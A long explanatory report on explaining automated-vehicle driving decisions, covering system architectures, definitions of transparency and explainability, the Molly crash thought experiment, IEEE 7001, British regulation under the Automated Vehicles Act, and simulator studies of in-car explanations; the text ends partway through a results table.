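# Explaining the decisions of automated vehicles: while driving, before approval and after a crash

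## What it means to explain a driving decision

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human watching the road, at least under set conditions. Engineers call the conditions they designed the system for, such as particular roads, weather and speeds, its operational design domain. Cars with these systems already carry paying passengers. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. When such a car brakes hard or hits someone, there is no driver to ask why.

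Explaining a driving decision means giving a particular person an understandable account of why the system did what it did. Demands for such explanations usually appeal to transparency, the most common principle in AI ethics. A survey cited in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found it in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines. The principle alone gives little guidance, because a passenger and a crash investigator want different things from an explanation, and the design of the driving software limits what either can get.

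### From sensors to brakes

A car is travelling at 40 km/h down a street lined with parked vehicles. Eighteen metres ahead, a pedestrian half hidden by a delivery van moves towards the road, and the car brakes.

In a modular system, separate programs do parts of this work and pass their results along. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual chain. Perception software uses the sensor data to list objects with their positions and speeds, in this case a stationary van and a probable pedestrian moving left at walking pace. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, and here it estimates a fair chance that the pedestrian will enter the lane. Planning software then computes a safe and comfortable path, which here means slowing down, and control software converts the plan into brake pressure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for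 Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) adds localisation, which determines the car's own position.

Each module passes its output to the next in a form an engineer can read. Suppose the car had braked half a second late. The object list would show whether perception found the pedestrian in time. If it did, the forecasts would show whether prediction expected the pedestrian to stand still. If the forecasts were sound, the fault would lie in the plan or its execution. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats being able to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of the design.

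In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out two drawbacks of the same hand-overs. Developers may tune perception for a detection score that has little to do with good driving, and the planner works from summaries that discard part of the sensor data. If the object list doesn't record where a person is looking, the planner cannot use that information.

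An end-to-end model is one trained network that turns sensor data into driving actions. In the strictest form, it takes in camera pixels and outputs steering or braking commands. The network computes many numbers in between, but nobody has labelled any of them "pedestrian". The car still brakes for the person behind the van, and may do it better, but it leaves no object list to inspect afterwards.

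Few current systems fit either description exactly. Guan and colleagues note that many influential end-to-end designs keep some structure between input and output, such as maps of occupied space or learned codes for single objects. They still count these designs as end-to-end because developers train all the parts together towards the final driving plan. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov likewise says that "end-to-end" describes how a network is trained, and that such a network can still have modules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system whose parts exchange learned numerical codes, but which also produces readable representations of objects and road elements. A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory that the main model proposes.

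If the braking car's planner receives learned codes as well as the object list, an engineer who finds "pedestrian" on the list knows what the system detected but not yet what made the car brake. The checking layer is another possible cause, since it may have rejected the main model's proposal to drive on.

Competing companies disagree about how much the choice of design matters. Waymo argues that pure end-to-end models risk "black box failures" because people cannot easily follow how they reach a decision. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end systems, and notes that the safety standards Waymo wants would also favour Waymo's head start. Understanding AI suspects that both sides exaggerate the difference, because Wayve's diagram of its supposedly unified model includes a "safety expert sub-system".

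### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, such as its design, limits, test results and records. A company that hands over the braking car's complete sensor log has been transparent, even if no recipient can make sense of it. Explainability is the possibility of giving a particular person an understandable account of why the system acted. A passenger who hears "slowing for a person behind the van" has an explanation, though very little information. Interpretability means that a specialist can follow how the model's own workings led from a given input to a given output. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) use the term only for techniques intended mostly for developers, and do not expect laypeople to understand such models quickly.

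These terms have no settled definitions, so readers of laws and standards have to check how each document uses them. Atakishiyev and colleagues use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. Winfield and colleagues treat explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the three terms. Transparency concerns "what happened", explainability concerns "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why". Under these definitions, the passenger's sentence about the van would count as interpretability.

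It matters more whether an explanation is true of the system or merely sounds right. A faithful explanation names what caused the decision. Suppose the software reports to the passenger that it braked for the pedestrian, when the deciding factor was the van's brake lights. The explanation is plausible, since there was a pedestrian and a careful driver would have slowed, but it is false. The car might not brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van with its lights off. According to the law firm note *Can AI Explain Itself?*, NIST's 2020 draft principles require an explanation to correctly reflect the process by which the system produced its output.

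Asking people whether they find an explanation convincing cannot show whether it is faithful to how the software made its decision. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, distinguish user studies, which measure qualities such as plausibility and trust, from quantitative tests of faithfulness, and observe that research on automated driving has mostly relied on user studies. One quantitative test is to alter the input and see whether the output changes. If the explanation is that the car braked for a pedestrian, an engineer could remove the pedestrian from the recorded scene and run the software again. If the car still brakes, the pedestrian was not necessary to the decision, and the explanation is at best incomplete. However, the software may react to oddities that the editing introduced and that no real street has.

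Explanations also differ in the question they answer. Omeiza and Kunze distinguish them roughly as follows, with the braking car supplied here as the example:

- A plain causal explanation answers "why?". The car braked because a pedestrian was about to enter its lane.
- A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?". The car braked and did not steer round the van because a cyclist was coming the other way.
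- A counterfactual explanation answers "what if?". Had the pedestrian been standing still, the car would have kept its speed.

"The car is braking" is none of these, because it describes the action without giving a cause. The contrastive form requires more information than the plain one, which only has to mention the pedestrian, because it depends on knowing which alternatives the software considered. A modular planner that scores several candidate paths can supply them, but a network that outputs a single command may never have represented the swerve. The counterfactual form is useful in practice because it makes a prediction about the software that an engineer can check with the same software version and a simulator.

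### Three moments

People may ask for an explanation while the car is driving, when its maker seeks approval, or after something has gone wrong.

| | While driving | Before approval | After a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Passengers, a standby driver, people on the street nearby | Approval authorities and auditors | Investigators, insurers, lawyers, the injured |
| Time available | Seconds or less | Weeks or months | Months, sometimes years |
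| Use of the answer | Deciding whether to trust the car, take over or keep clear | Deciding whether the vehicle may go on the road | Finding the cause, assigning responsibility, repairing the system |
| How an error would show | Seldom at the time; later, if engineers check the account against the car's data | Tests, simulations or later road data contradict it | Recordings, physical evidence or a replay contradict it |

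There is very little time to explain a decision while driving. At 40 km/h the car covers eighteen metres in about 1.6 seconds, enough for perhaps four spoken words. An explanation of an emergency stop therefore mostly arrives after the stop, too late to help anyone avoid the pedestrian, though it can still reassure or inform a passenger. The passenger also can't easily catch a mistake, because the van blocks their view too and they have no access to the data. Yet people seem to want explanations in these situations. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) cites a study in which people agreed on the need for explanations more in near-crashes and emergencies than in ordinary driving.

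Before approval, the authority usually wants to know how the car will behave in a class of situations, such as whenever a pedestrian may be hidden behind a parked vehicle, rather than why it braked on one occasion. It also wants reasons to believe the maker's account. The maker often responds with a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence. This argument can later prove wrong, and regulators plan for that. *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023), a set of slides from the International Telecommunication Union (the United Nations agency for telecommunications), separates authorising the intended behaviour, on evidence from tests and simulation, from monitoring the actual behaviour on the road.

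After a crash, specialists have time to study the car's decision, but they are limited by the evidence. If the car did not store what its software detected, they cannot recover it, so what to record has to be decided years before anyone asks for an explanation.

### The Molly problem

A thought experiment illustrates that last difficulty. An unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a young girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. The question is what should happen next.

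According to ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), the Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised the case as a counterpoint to the trolley problem, the puzzle about whom a vehicle should hit when it must hit someone. They deliberately left out the details of the crash so that people would think about the many ways it could have happened. Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the ITU focus group on AI for driving, told Swissinfo that the aim was to focus attention on the question "what level of explainability do you need in the AI system".

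Nobody can describe the crash in this case, because there is no driver or passenger to testify and Molly may be dead or too young to help. The car may not have registered that it hit anyone, in which case it drives on and nobody knows there is a crash to explain until someone finds her. ITU's 2021 report therefore treats detecting the collision as a critical part of the problem.

ITU surveyed the public about the case. In the 2023 slides, 99 per cent of respondents expect the system to recall the time and place of the collision, 96 per cent whether it detected Molly, 91 per cent whether it detected her as a human, and 97 per cent whether it took action to reduce the risk. The slides give no sample size, and respondents gave up nothing by wanting a record, so figures this close to 100 per cent are little help in judging which data matter most. In a related study in the 2021 report, most participants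 believed that automated vehicles would stop, call the police and record the scene after a crash, although the vehicles of the day did not fully have these abilities and might never be required to. Participants were markedly less willing to pay for the equipment than to say they preferred cars that had it.

Every item in the slides is a plain fact, such as a place, a speed or the action the car took, and none explains why the car acted as it did. Under the definitions above, they are matters of transparency. The 2021 report goes further and lists what a developer would have to show: whether and when the system observed Molly, when it classified her as a pedestrian, how it predicted her movement and how accurate the predictions were, which other hazards it was tracking, and why its behaviour still ended in a collision. The list follows the modular chain almost step by step. A developer with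 a strict end-to-end model would have trouble with the middle items, since the network may not have "classified" anything at any point. According to the report, an honest answer might also clear the car of blame, if the evidence showed that it perceived and predicted correctly and no better outcome was available.

The focus group meant the case to influence rules. ITU (2020) presented it to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles, and suggested that the vehicles' on-board recorders should collect more data.

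### Grading transparency by audience

Engineers have tried to turn these different needs into requirements that an assessor can test. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, applies to all autonomous systems, including cars. It sets separate levels of transparency for five audiences, and IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the levels as running from minimally acceptable to stringent. Winfield and colleagues, who worked on the standard, describe a draft in which the levels run from zero (no transparency) to five (the most that is achievable), and the assessor checks at each level whether a stated property is present or absent.

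For users, level 1 is a manual that describes how the machine behaves in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive version of that manual. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is a function that answers "what would you do if…?". The draft did not define level 5. The passenger in the braking car would need level 3 to get a causal explanation and level 4 to ask what the car would do about the next van.

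The ladder for accident investigators is the one relevant to Molly. It begins with a device that can play back the scene around the machine. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the machine's physical actions. Level 3 puts the log into a standard format and adds high-level decisions, such as "give way". At level 4 the log must also contain the reasons for those decisions, which requires access to the control system's internal processes. Level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

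The paper covers the remaining audiences in less detail, partly through worked examples about a toy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner. For the general public, a machine should first be recognisable as a machine. At higher levels, it should show where its sensors are, and the public should be able to learn what data it keeps. Safety certifiers start with documents showing how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels may need the source code and details of the training data. Lawyers and expert witnesses use what the other groups receive and also evidence about the company: its quality management, an ethical risk assessment and, at level 4, complete audit trails.

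A system can have a high grade for one audience and a low grade for another. A robotaxi, for example, could log reasons for investigators but offer its passengers no more than a manual. A system also needs only level 1 for a single audience to comply, and Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that a bare statement of compliance would mislead.

Their drafting group also argued over whether a log is enough or the machine should supply an interpretation with it. An interpretation helps people who cannot read logs, but the system generates it, so it can introduce errors that the log did not contain. They add that explanations have been known to make people over-confident in a model. The problem is acute at level 4 for investigators, because a "reason" in the log is itself a claim about the software, and somebody still has to test whether it is faithful.

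## Great Britain: two duties to explain, and a principle left out

IEEE's standard is voluntary, but a government can make explanation a condition of putting cars on the road. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) proposed this in August 2022, in the UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles*. The proposal followed interviews with 32 experts and was meant to help ministers prepare new rules for automated vehicles. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the safety principles that the government has since drafted under the Act leave out explainability.

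### What the CDEI asked for

The CDEI addressed its recommendations to the company that submits a vehicle for approval, which may be the carmaker, a software developer or a joint venture between the two.

Under Recommendation 28, which applies before approval, the company should design the vehicle so that its key decisions in a "bounded test scenario" can be explained. This is presumably a test whose limits the company and the approving authority know in advance. An example would be a street with a car travelling at 40 km/h and a pedestrian behind a parked van. The explanation goes to the authority as part of the safety case and, where appropriate, to the firm that operates the car without a driver.

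Recommendation 29 would require the same thing after an incident. It covers the lead-up to collisions, near misses and other "notifiable events", whatever their cause, so a company would have to explain its car's decisions even when another driver caused the crash. The explanation would go to crash investigators and to a regulator considering a penalty. Other parties with a legitimate need could also receive it if the authority had agreed to this when it approved the vehicle.

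Both recommendations concern design. The car doesn't have to produce the explanation itself. The CDEI deliberately avoided prescribing a method, and expected that a company might go through its logs or replay them in a simulator. An engineer could therefore take weeks over an explanation and still satisfy either recommendation.

Only Recommendation 29 sets a standard for the explanation, which must be good enough to "identify and rectify causes of undesirable behaviours". An explanation that is plausible but wrong will eventually fail that test. Suppose a car brakes too late behind a van because it was waiting for the van's brake lights, but its engineers blame the pedestrian detector. They will improve the detector, and the next car will still brake too late. Recommendation 28 sets no such standard, so the approving authority would need another way to tell whether a convincing explanation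 is also faithful. Neither recommendation defines a "key" decision.

Neither duty gives passengers an explanation while the car is moving. The UK government's 2022 report defines explainability as being able to understand why a system acts as it does, "both in real-time and in hindsight", but its only real-time proposal is "digital commentary driving". The British Standards Institution uses this term for explanations during normal operation that help developers check the system. For the public, the CDEI wanted a readable summary of each safety case and published investigations of serious incidents. It thought regulators and expert witnesses would have to explain the technical material.

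### Why the CDEI wanted explanations

The argument starts from the premise that a car has no moral autonomy and so can't be held accountable. Its actions must therefore be traceable to the people who designed and operate it. The Law Commissions, which review the law of England and Wales and of Scotland, had already concluded that it would be unreasonable to blame an individual programmer. Responsibility therefore falls on the company, and a regulator would struggle to enforce it without finding out what happened in the software.

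In its report, the UK government asks for about as much explanation as people now need to hold a human driver accountable. This standard is fairly modest. After a crash, a court can hear what the driver saw and did and compare it with what a careful driver would have done, without examining the driver's brain. By analogy, it might be enough to know what the car detected, predicted and chose to do, even if nobody can say how the network recognised a pedestrian.

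The CDEI could not have asked for much more, because it accepted that it may be impossible to know with certainty why some vision systems put an object or a person in a particular category. It thought the parts that determine speed and direction were easier to explain, since many of them followed written rules. It left a proposed committee on the ethics and safety of automated vehicles to decide exactly how explainable the systems should be.

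Recommendation 29 is nevertheless stricter than the comparison with human drivers suggests. A driver's confused account of a crash concerns one driver, but a whole fleet runs the same software, so a fault will recur until someone corrects it. In a modular car, a partial explanation may be enough to correct the fault. If the logs show that the perception system misclassified a crouching pedestrian as a bag, engineers can retrain it on more crouching pedestrians and test it again without knowing which pixels caused the error.

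The assumption about rule-based planning holds less well now that companies such as Wayve build end-to-end models. In a strictly end-to-end model, the unexplained part may extend from the camera to the brakes.

The CDEI also cites a survey by the research project Driverless Futures? of 4,860 members of the British public. In it, 91 per cent agreed that companies "must be able to explain the actions taken by their vehicles", and 92 per cent agreed that investigators must get all the data after a collision. As in ITU's survey about Molly, respondents could agree without giving anything up. When another question made them choose, 68 per cent preferred that companies publish the full details of how their AI works, while 12 per cent would let companies keep the details private. On this point the public went further than the CDEI, which wanted a balance between trade secrets and the sharing of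 data. The 91 per cent figure also doesn't show who respondents thought should receive the explanation, since a person thinking of crash investigators and a person who would like the car to talk to its passengers could both have agreed.

### What the Automated Vehicles Act does

The Act implements the results of a four-year review by the Law Commissions, and the CDEI meant its own report to complement that review. Later regulations will supply much of the Act's detail. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence that opened in December 2025, sets out how the department interprets the Act and what it still has to decide.

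A car needs two clearances before it may drive itself on British roads. Type approval confirms that it meets technical standards, most of which come from United Nations regulations. For authorisation, it must then pass a "self-driving test" of whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and circumstances intended for it. A named company is responsible for keeping the car up to that standard throughout its life.

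Regulators have strong powers to obtain information from that company. The government can make authorisation conditional on collecting and sharing particular data. An in-use regulator will check that authorised cars continue to drive safely and legally. After an incident, it can issue a notice demanding specified information or summoning someone to answer questions. Anyone who ignores such a notice commits an offence, and so does a company that gives false or misleading information about the safety of its cars. Giving false or misleading information is a more serious offence if the truth would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone. Senior managers who consented to the offence can go to prison.

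These duties of transparency require the company to hand over what it has and be truthful about it. The power to summon people comes closest to a demand for an explanation, because the regulator can ask an engineer why the car braked late, and the cause of an incident is one factor in its choice of penalty. But if the engineer truthfully replies that nobody at the company can tell, that answer seems to be neither false nor a refusal under the department's account of the offences. The CDEI's recommendations would have closed this gap by requiring the company to build a car for which it could answer the question.

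The Act also provides for statutory inspectors, who will investigate incidents without apportioning blame or liability. The Department for Transport is modelling them on the British branches that investigate air, marine and rail accidents. They can investigate any incident that could have caused damage, including near misses, even if they don't suspect the automated car of being at fault. They will be able to examine sensor logs and camera footage, enter premises and bring in technical experts. They will report their findings and make non-binding recommendations. They cannot impose penalties, and a firewall will prevent the in-use regulator from obtaining evidence from them. The department hopes that this separation will encourage open reporting.

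Under Recommendation 29, explanations would have gone to a collision investigation unit and an in-use regulator. Parliament has now provided for both bodies, but their powers cover only evidence that exists.

### Ten principles about driving

The Act requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a car passes the self-driving test. The government of 2023 to 2024 listed explainability as a possible principle when it introduced the bill. In June 2025, the next government proposed dropping explainability and two other candidates in its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*: the ability to drive without human monitoring, and cyber resilience.

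Officials gave their reasons in only a few lines. They described explainability as "a core enabler of regulating AI safety" and expected it to help both the in-use regulator and the no-blame investigations. They also said that it was a developing area of research, that policy on it was still under consideration, and that expectations for companies "may be set within the wider regulatory framework", but they didn't say where in that framework. They were more definite about the other two candidates. Type approval and authorisation would deal with driving without human monitoring, and an existing UN regulation would deal with cyber resilience.

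The department received 80 responses, which *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) summarised a year later. Of the 61 respondents who answered the question on the three omissions, 61 per cent agreed with the government, 26 per cent disagreed and 13 per cent did not know. These figures are weak evidence of views on explainability, because a single question covered all three omissions. Someone who was content with the omission of cyber resilience but not of explainability had to give one answer for both. The sample was also small and self-selected. Respondents to the whole call included eleven safety and road-user groups, nine insurance bodies and seven developers or manufacturers, but no academic institution.

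Most of those who disagreed, about sixteen respondents in all, wanted a principle on cyber resilience, on explainability or on both. Supporters of an explainability principle mainly argued that people need to understand why the cars behave as they do in order to trust them. They also feared that leaving it out would weaken ethical oversight of safety decisions and make fairness harder to ensure. Even some respondents who agreed with the government insisted that the omission must not reduce safety, security or transparency.

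The government kept to its position. On 17 June 2026 it published a draft statement for consultation in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under the ten draft principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
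7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within their design limits
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

The fifth principle includes signalling the car's intentions to other road users, which is the closest the draft comes to an explanation while the car is driving. An indicator light shows a cyclist what the car is about to do, but not why. Respondents had also suggested "transparent and risk-based decision taking" as a quality specific to automated vehicles, but the government did not make it a principle. It wrote that explainability and cyber resilience were "best dealt with elsewhere".

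### Where "elsewhere" might be

For cyber resilience, the consultation refers readers to the December 2025 call for evidence, which has a section on the subject. It does not refer them there for explainability. In the call's material on authorisation, in-use regulation and incident investigation, the Department for Transport neither sets out a duty to make a car's decisions explainable nor asks whether there should be one.

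Some of the department's text comes close to the subject of explanation. It lists possible requirements for vehicles, including recognising when they have left their operational design domain, obeying speed limits, and storing, protecting and sharing information. Stored information could support an explanation, depending on what the recorder has to keep, but a company could record everything required and still not know why its planner kept the vehicle moving. The department also asks how inspectors should write their reports so that the public can understand them. Such reports would explain the vehicle's decisions to the public only if inspectors could get an explanation from the company.

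The government has the power to create a duty but has not yet published one. Section 5 of the Act allows it to set requirements that a company must meet before authorisation and continue to meet afterwards, and these could include a version of Recommendation 28 or 29 without a new law. The UN regulation on automated driving, with which Britain wants to align its approvals, may also cover some of the same requirements through the safety case.

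Responses to the draft statement were due by 9 September 2026, according to the print version of the UK government's consultation, *Automated Vehicles*. ITS UK, a trade body, supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). By early December there was no news of a government decision. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and the Department for Transport expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

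### Whether it belongs in the statement

The statement is meant to help a minister judge how a car drives, which explainability does not describe. A car could make a terrible decision that its engineers can explain perfectly, or drive for years without hurting anyone even though they cannot say how it recognises a cyclist. An assessor can check whether a car slows for a pedestrian behind a van by setting up the scene on a test track and watching. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already worked with the vehicle certifiers to adapt the examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. The UK government also left software updates, seat-belt checks and cooperation with investigations to other rules, so it did not single out explainability.

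A principle on explainability would also be hard to assess. Officials would have to decide what counts as a sufficient explanation while the research is still unsettled, and companies might respond with persuasive documents that nobody can check. Winfield and colleagues warn that explanations can make people over-confident, and this applies to approval officials as well as users.

Several respondents also wanted British rules to stay close to international ones, and asked the government not to add anything to the UN requirements. The government accepted similar reasoning when it declined to demand more than the standard of a careful and competent human driver, partly because extra requirements might delay the cars and their safety benefits. It did not use this argument against explainability, although a developer could.

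On the other side, respondents pressed the argument from public trust most, but it is not a very good one. Few passengers will read a statement addressed to the Secretary of State, and a principle in it would not by itself give them an explanation. Fairness is a better reason. If a car leaves less room for wheelchair users than for other pedestrians, road data may eventually reveal the difference, but engineers cannot fix it until they know whether the car fails to recognise wheelchairs or recognises them and plans badly.

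The limits of testing are an even better reason. The UK government rejected a numerical safety target partly because the first British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Authorisation will therefore have to rely heavily on tests, which only cover situations that somebody thought of. A car that slows for the van's brake lights will pass any test in which those lights are on. If the company had to explain the decision, as under Recommendation 28, it might discover the mistake before the car met a van with its lights off. More tests could also reveal it, probably with greater certainty, but only if someone thought to switch off the lights.

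The omission also matters after authorisation. Each year the Secretary of State must publish an assessment of the self-driving fleet, including how far its performance is consistent with the statement. A subject missing from the statement is not guaranteed to be covered in that assessment.

Even so, a duty to explain probably belongs in the authorisation requirements rather than the statement. The government could copy Recommendation 29 into them almost word for word, and the in-use regulator could enforce it. The timing matters more than the choice of document, because companies decide what a car will record, and whether its planner leaves results that people can read, long before any crash. Companies hoping for British authorisation in 2027 or 2028 are making these decisions now, without knowing what the inspectors will expect them to explain.

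## Experiments on telling occupants why the car acts

The British proposals would leave passengers in a moving car without an explanation, though many people say they would like one. In *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people surveyed expected to trust an automated car significantly more if it could explain its actions. Researchers have tested this since at least 2014, mostly in driving simulators, and explanations have raised trust much less reliably than the respondents expected.

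### How much a voice can say in time

A ten-word sentence takes four seconds to say at 150 words a minute. A car at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres in that time, but if it brakes hard on a dry road, it stops in roughly two seconds. If the car announces "Braking because a pedestrian is stepping out behind the van" as it brakes, it will therefore have stopped before the passenger hears the word "stepping".

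People can talk faster than that. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded a driving instructor who commented aloud while driving around London. The comments they quote last between 4 and 21 seconds. In the shortest, the instructor said about twenty words in four seconds to explain what would have happened if he had tried to pass a bus. Even at that pace, ten words take about two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres. He usually described what he could see ahead, then said what he planned to do, and saved general remarks for when the car was moving steadily again.

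Speech therefore suits a manoeuvre that the software has planned several seconds ahead, or one that is already over.

### The action or the reason, before or after

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared the content of such messages. Sixty-four students drove a simulated car that braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker appeared, but otherwise left the driving to them. About a second before the braking, some drivers heard what the car was going to do ("Car is braking") and others heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). A third group heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing. The combined sentence has seven words and takes almost three seconds to say at ordinary speed, so the car was probably braking before these drivers heard why.

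Drivers who heard a reason, with or without the action, gave the car higher ratings for qualities such as intelligence and reliability. Those who heard only the action drove worst, running off the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for drivers who heard both. The researchers suspect that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge and pay less attention to steering, which they still had to do themselves.

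This is the best evidence that the wording of a message can affect safety, but it is limited. Each group had only sixteen drivers, and of six measures of driving, including collisions, only this one differed significantly. Hearing "Obstacle ahead" was no different from hearing nothing, so the reason may have helped mainly by undoing the harm of the bare announcement. Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message made drivers feel worse, which they attribute to information overload. However, they state that higher scores on their scale mean more positive feelings, then describe the group with the higher score as the least positive, so this result is hard to interpret.

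Five years later, *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) varied the timing of the explanations. Each of the 32 participants took four drives in a simulator that did all the driving, with three unexpected events per drive. On one drive they heard no explanations. On another they heard an explanation seven seconds before each action, and on another within a second after it. On the remaining drive they had to approve each action before the car carried it out.

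Participants gave the highest trust ratings when the explanation came before the action. When the researchers averaged the ratings for early and late explanations, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Asking for permission did not raise trust either, and participants thought a car that asked was less intelligent than one that announced its plan. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between any of the drives.

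The design is weakened by the fact that each drive had different events. The drive with late explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly, while the drive with early ones included a traffic jam and an oversized vehicle, so the truck may account for some of the difference in trust. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments that Du and colleagues review. In those, messages before the action generally improved people's attitudes to the car, while an explanation given after a request to take over did not increase trust.

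At 50 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in seven seconds. Software can often give seven seconds' notice of a traffic jam, but not of a pedestrian whom the sensors can't detect until the last moment. The evidence that early explanations raise trust therefore comes from events that the car could detect well in advance.

### Which events people want explained

There is only weak evidence that people most want explanations in near-crashes, when there is least time to give them. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, showed 18 people, most of them students, 38 short clips of real driving and asked them to rate how necessary an explanation would be from 1 to 10. The average rating for a clip ranged from 2.27 to 8.22. Of all the event types, near-crashes correlated most strongly with the need for an explanation, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about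 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The presence of pedestrians made almost no difference.

Participants also disagreed, least about a sudden stop and most about a car that was gradually speeding up. Those classed as aggressive drivers wanted explanations less than cautious drivers did. Shen and colleagues then trained a network on 1,103 clips to predict when an explanation was needed. At best it scored 0.68 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing scored 0.54. Participants heard no explanations while watching the clips, so their ratings show what they thought they would want, which may differ from what they would tolerate on a daily commute.

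*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested what people tolerate. It placed 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality car, where they either watched the road or used a phone. In one half of the experiment, a recorded voice described every event as it happened. In the other half, the voice followed rules, set in advance by the researchers, about what to announce and when. It announced an approaching emergency vehicle at once. It announced a later arrival time after 20 seconds, during a pause in the phone task. It did not mention a crossing pedestrian if the passenger was watching the road.

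Participants found the selective voice much less interruptive (2.14 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.71) and its timing more appropriate. Average trust was almost identical, at 4.96 and 4.95. Usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71, but only because of the events without a message. Participants did not find messages that came 20 seconds late significantly less useful than immediate ones, so a passenger who can't do anything about an event apparently loses little by hearing about it later.

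Some passengers had treated the voice as proof that the car had noticed what they had noticed. One of them said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". This concern seems to depend on how much people already trust automated cars. Participants with more initial trust tended to prefer the selective timing more strongly, with a correlation of 0.79, which is very high for a study of this kind. A single setting for all passengers would therefore annoy some and worry others.

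Leaving out a visible pedestrian also assumes that the passenger can see. Blind and low-vision passengers need to be told about obvious events as much as hidden ones. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) draws on accounts from blind and low-vision people, who described trusting others with their lives as a normal part of getting around. They were less put off by the idea of a driverless car than one might expect, but their trust had limits, and the researchers conclude that timely explanations are critical to keeping it.

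### Explanations that contain mistakes

The explanations in the experiments so far were correct. Real perception software makes mistakes, many of them harmless, and a detailed explanation can reveal them to occupants.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Oxford gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator (*A Transparency Paradox?*, 2024). On one ride the explanations were vague, calling a bicycle or a van a "vehicle", a pedestrian a "road user" and a red light a "traffic sign". On another they were specific, with one mistake in 22. On the remaining ride they were specific but wrong half the time, for instance naming a cyclist when the person crossing was on foot. The mistakes never affected the driving, which was lawful and free of collisions on all three rides.

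Passengers were about equally anxious on the vague ride (2.81 on a seven-point scale) and the specific ride with one mistake (2.79). Anxiety rose to 3.93 on the ride with mistakes in half the explanations. Passengers could press a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it an average of 4.9 times on that ride, compared with 1.64 on the ride with one mistake. Their sense of safety fell from 4.93 to 3.86.

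These results do not show that detail is good or bad in itself. Omeiza and colleagues write in their summary that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety, but the vague ride scored 4.89 for safety, almost the same as the accurate specific ride, and they found no significant difference. No ride combined vague explanations with a known high rate of mistakes, so they could not measure how much vagueness would have calmed passengers in a car with poor perception.

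A vaguer term such as "road user" probably would have calmed the passengers, because it is correct for both cyclists and pedestrians. A company that wants relaxed passengers therefore has a reason to keep its explanations vague. That would have been harmless in the simulator, where the researchers had made sure that the mistakes didn't matter. On a real street, passengers have good reason to worry if the car's software misreads a green light as switched off, as it did on the worst ride, and a vague explanation would hide the problem from them.

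Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied mistakes in explanations with a larger sample. They showed 232 people in the United States videos of simulated driving, each in three versions with the same driving but different explanations. In one version the explanation was correct, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In another the action was right but the reason was wrong, with a cyclist in place of the pedestrian. In the third both were wrong, and participants heard that the car was merging right when it was braking.

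| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car and not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

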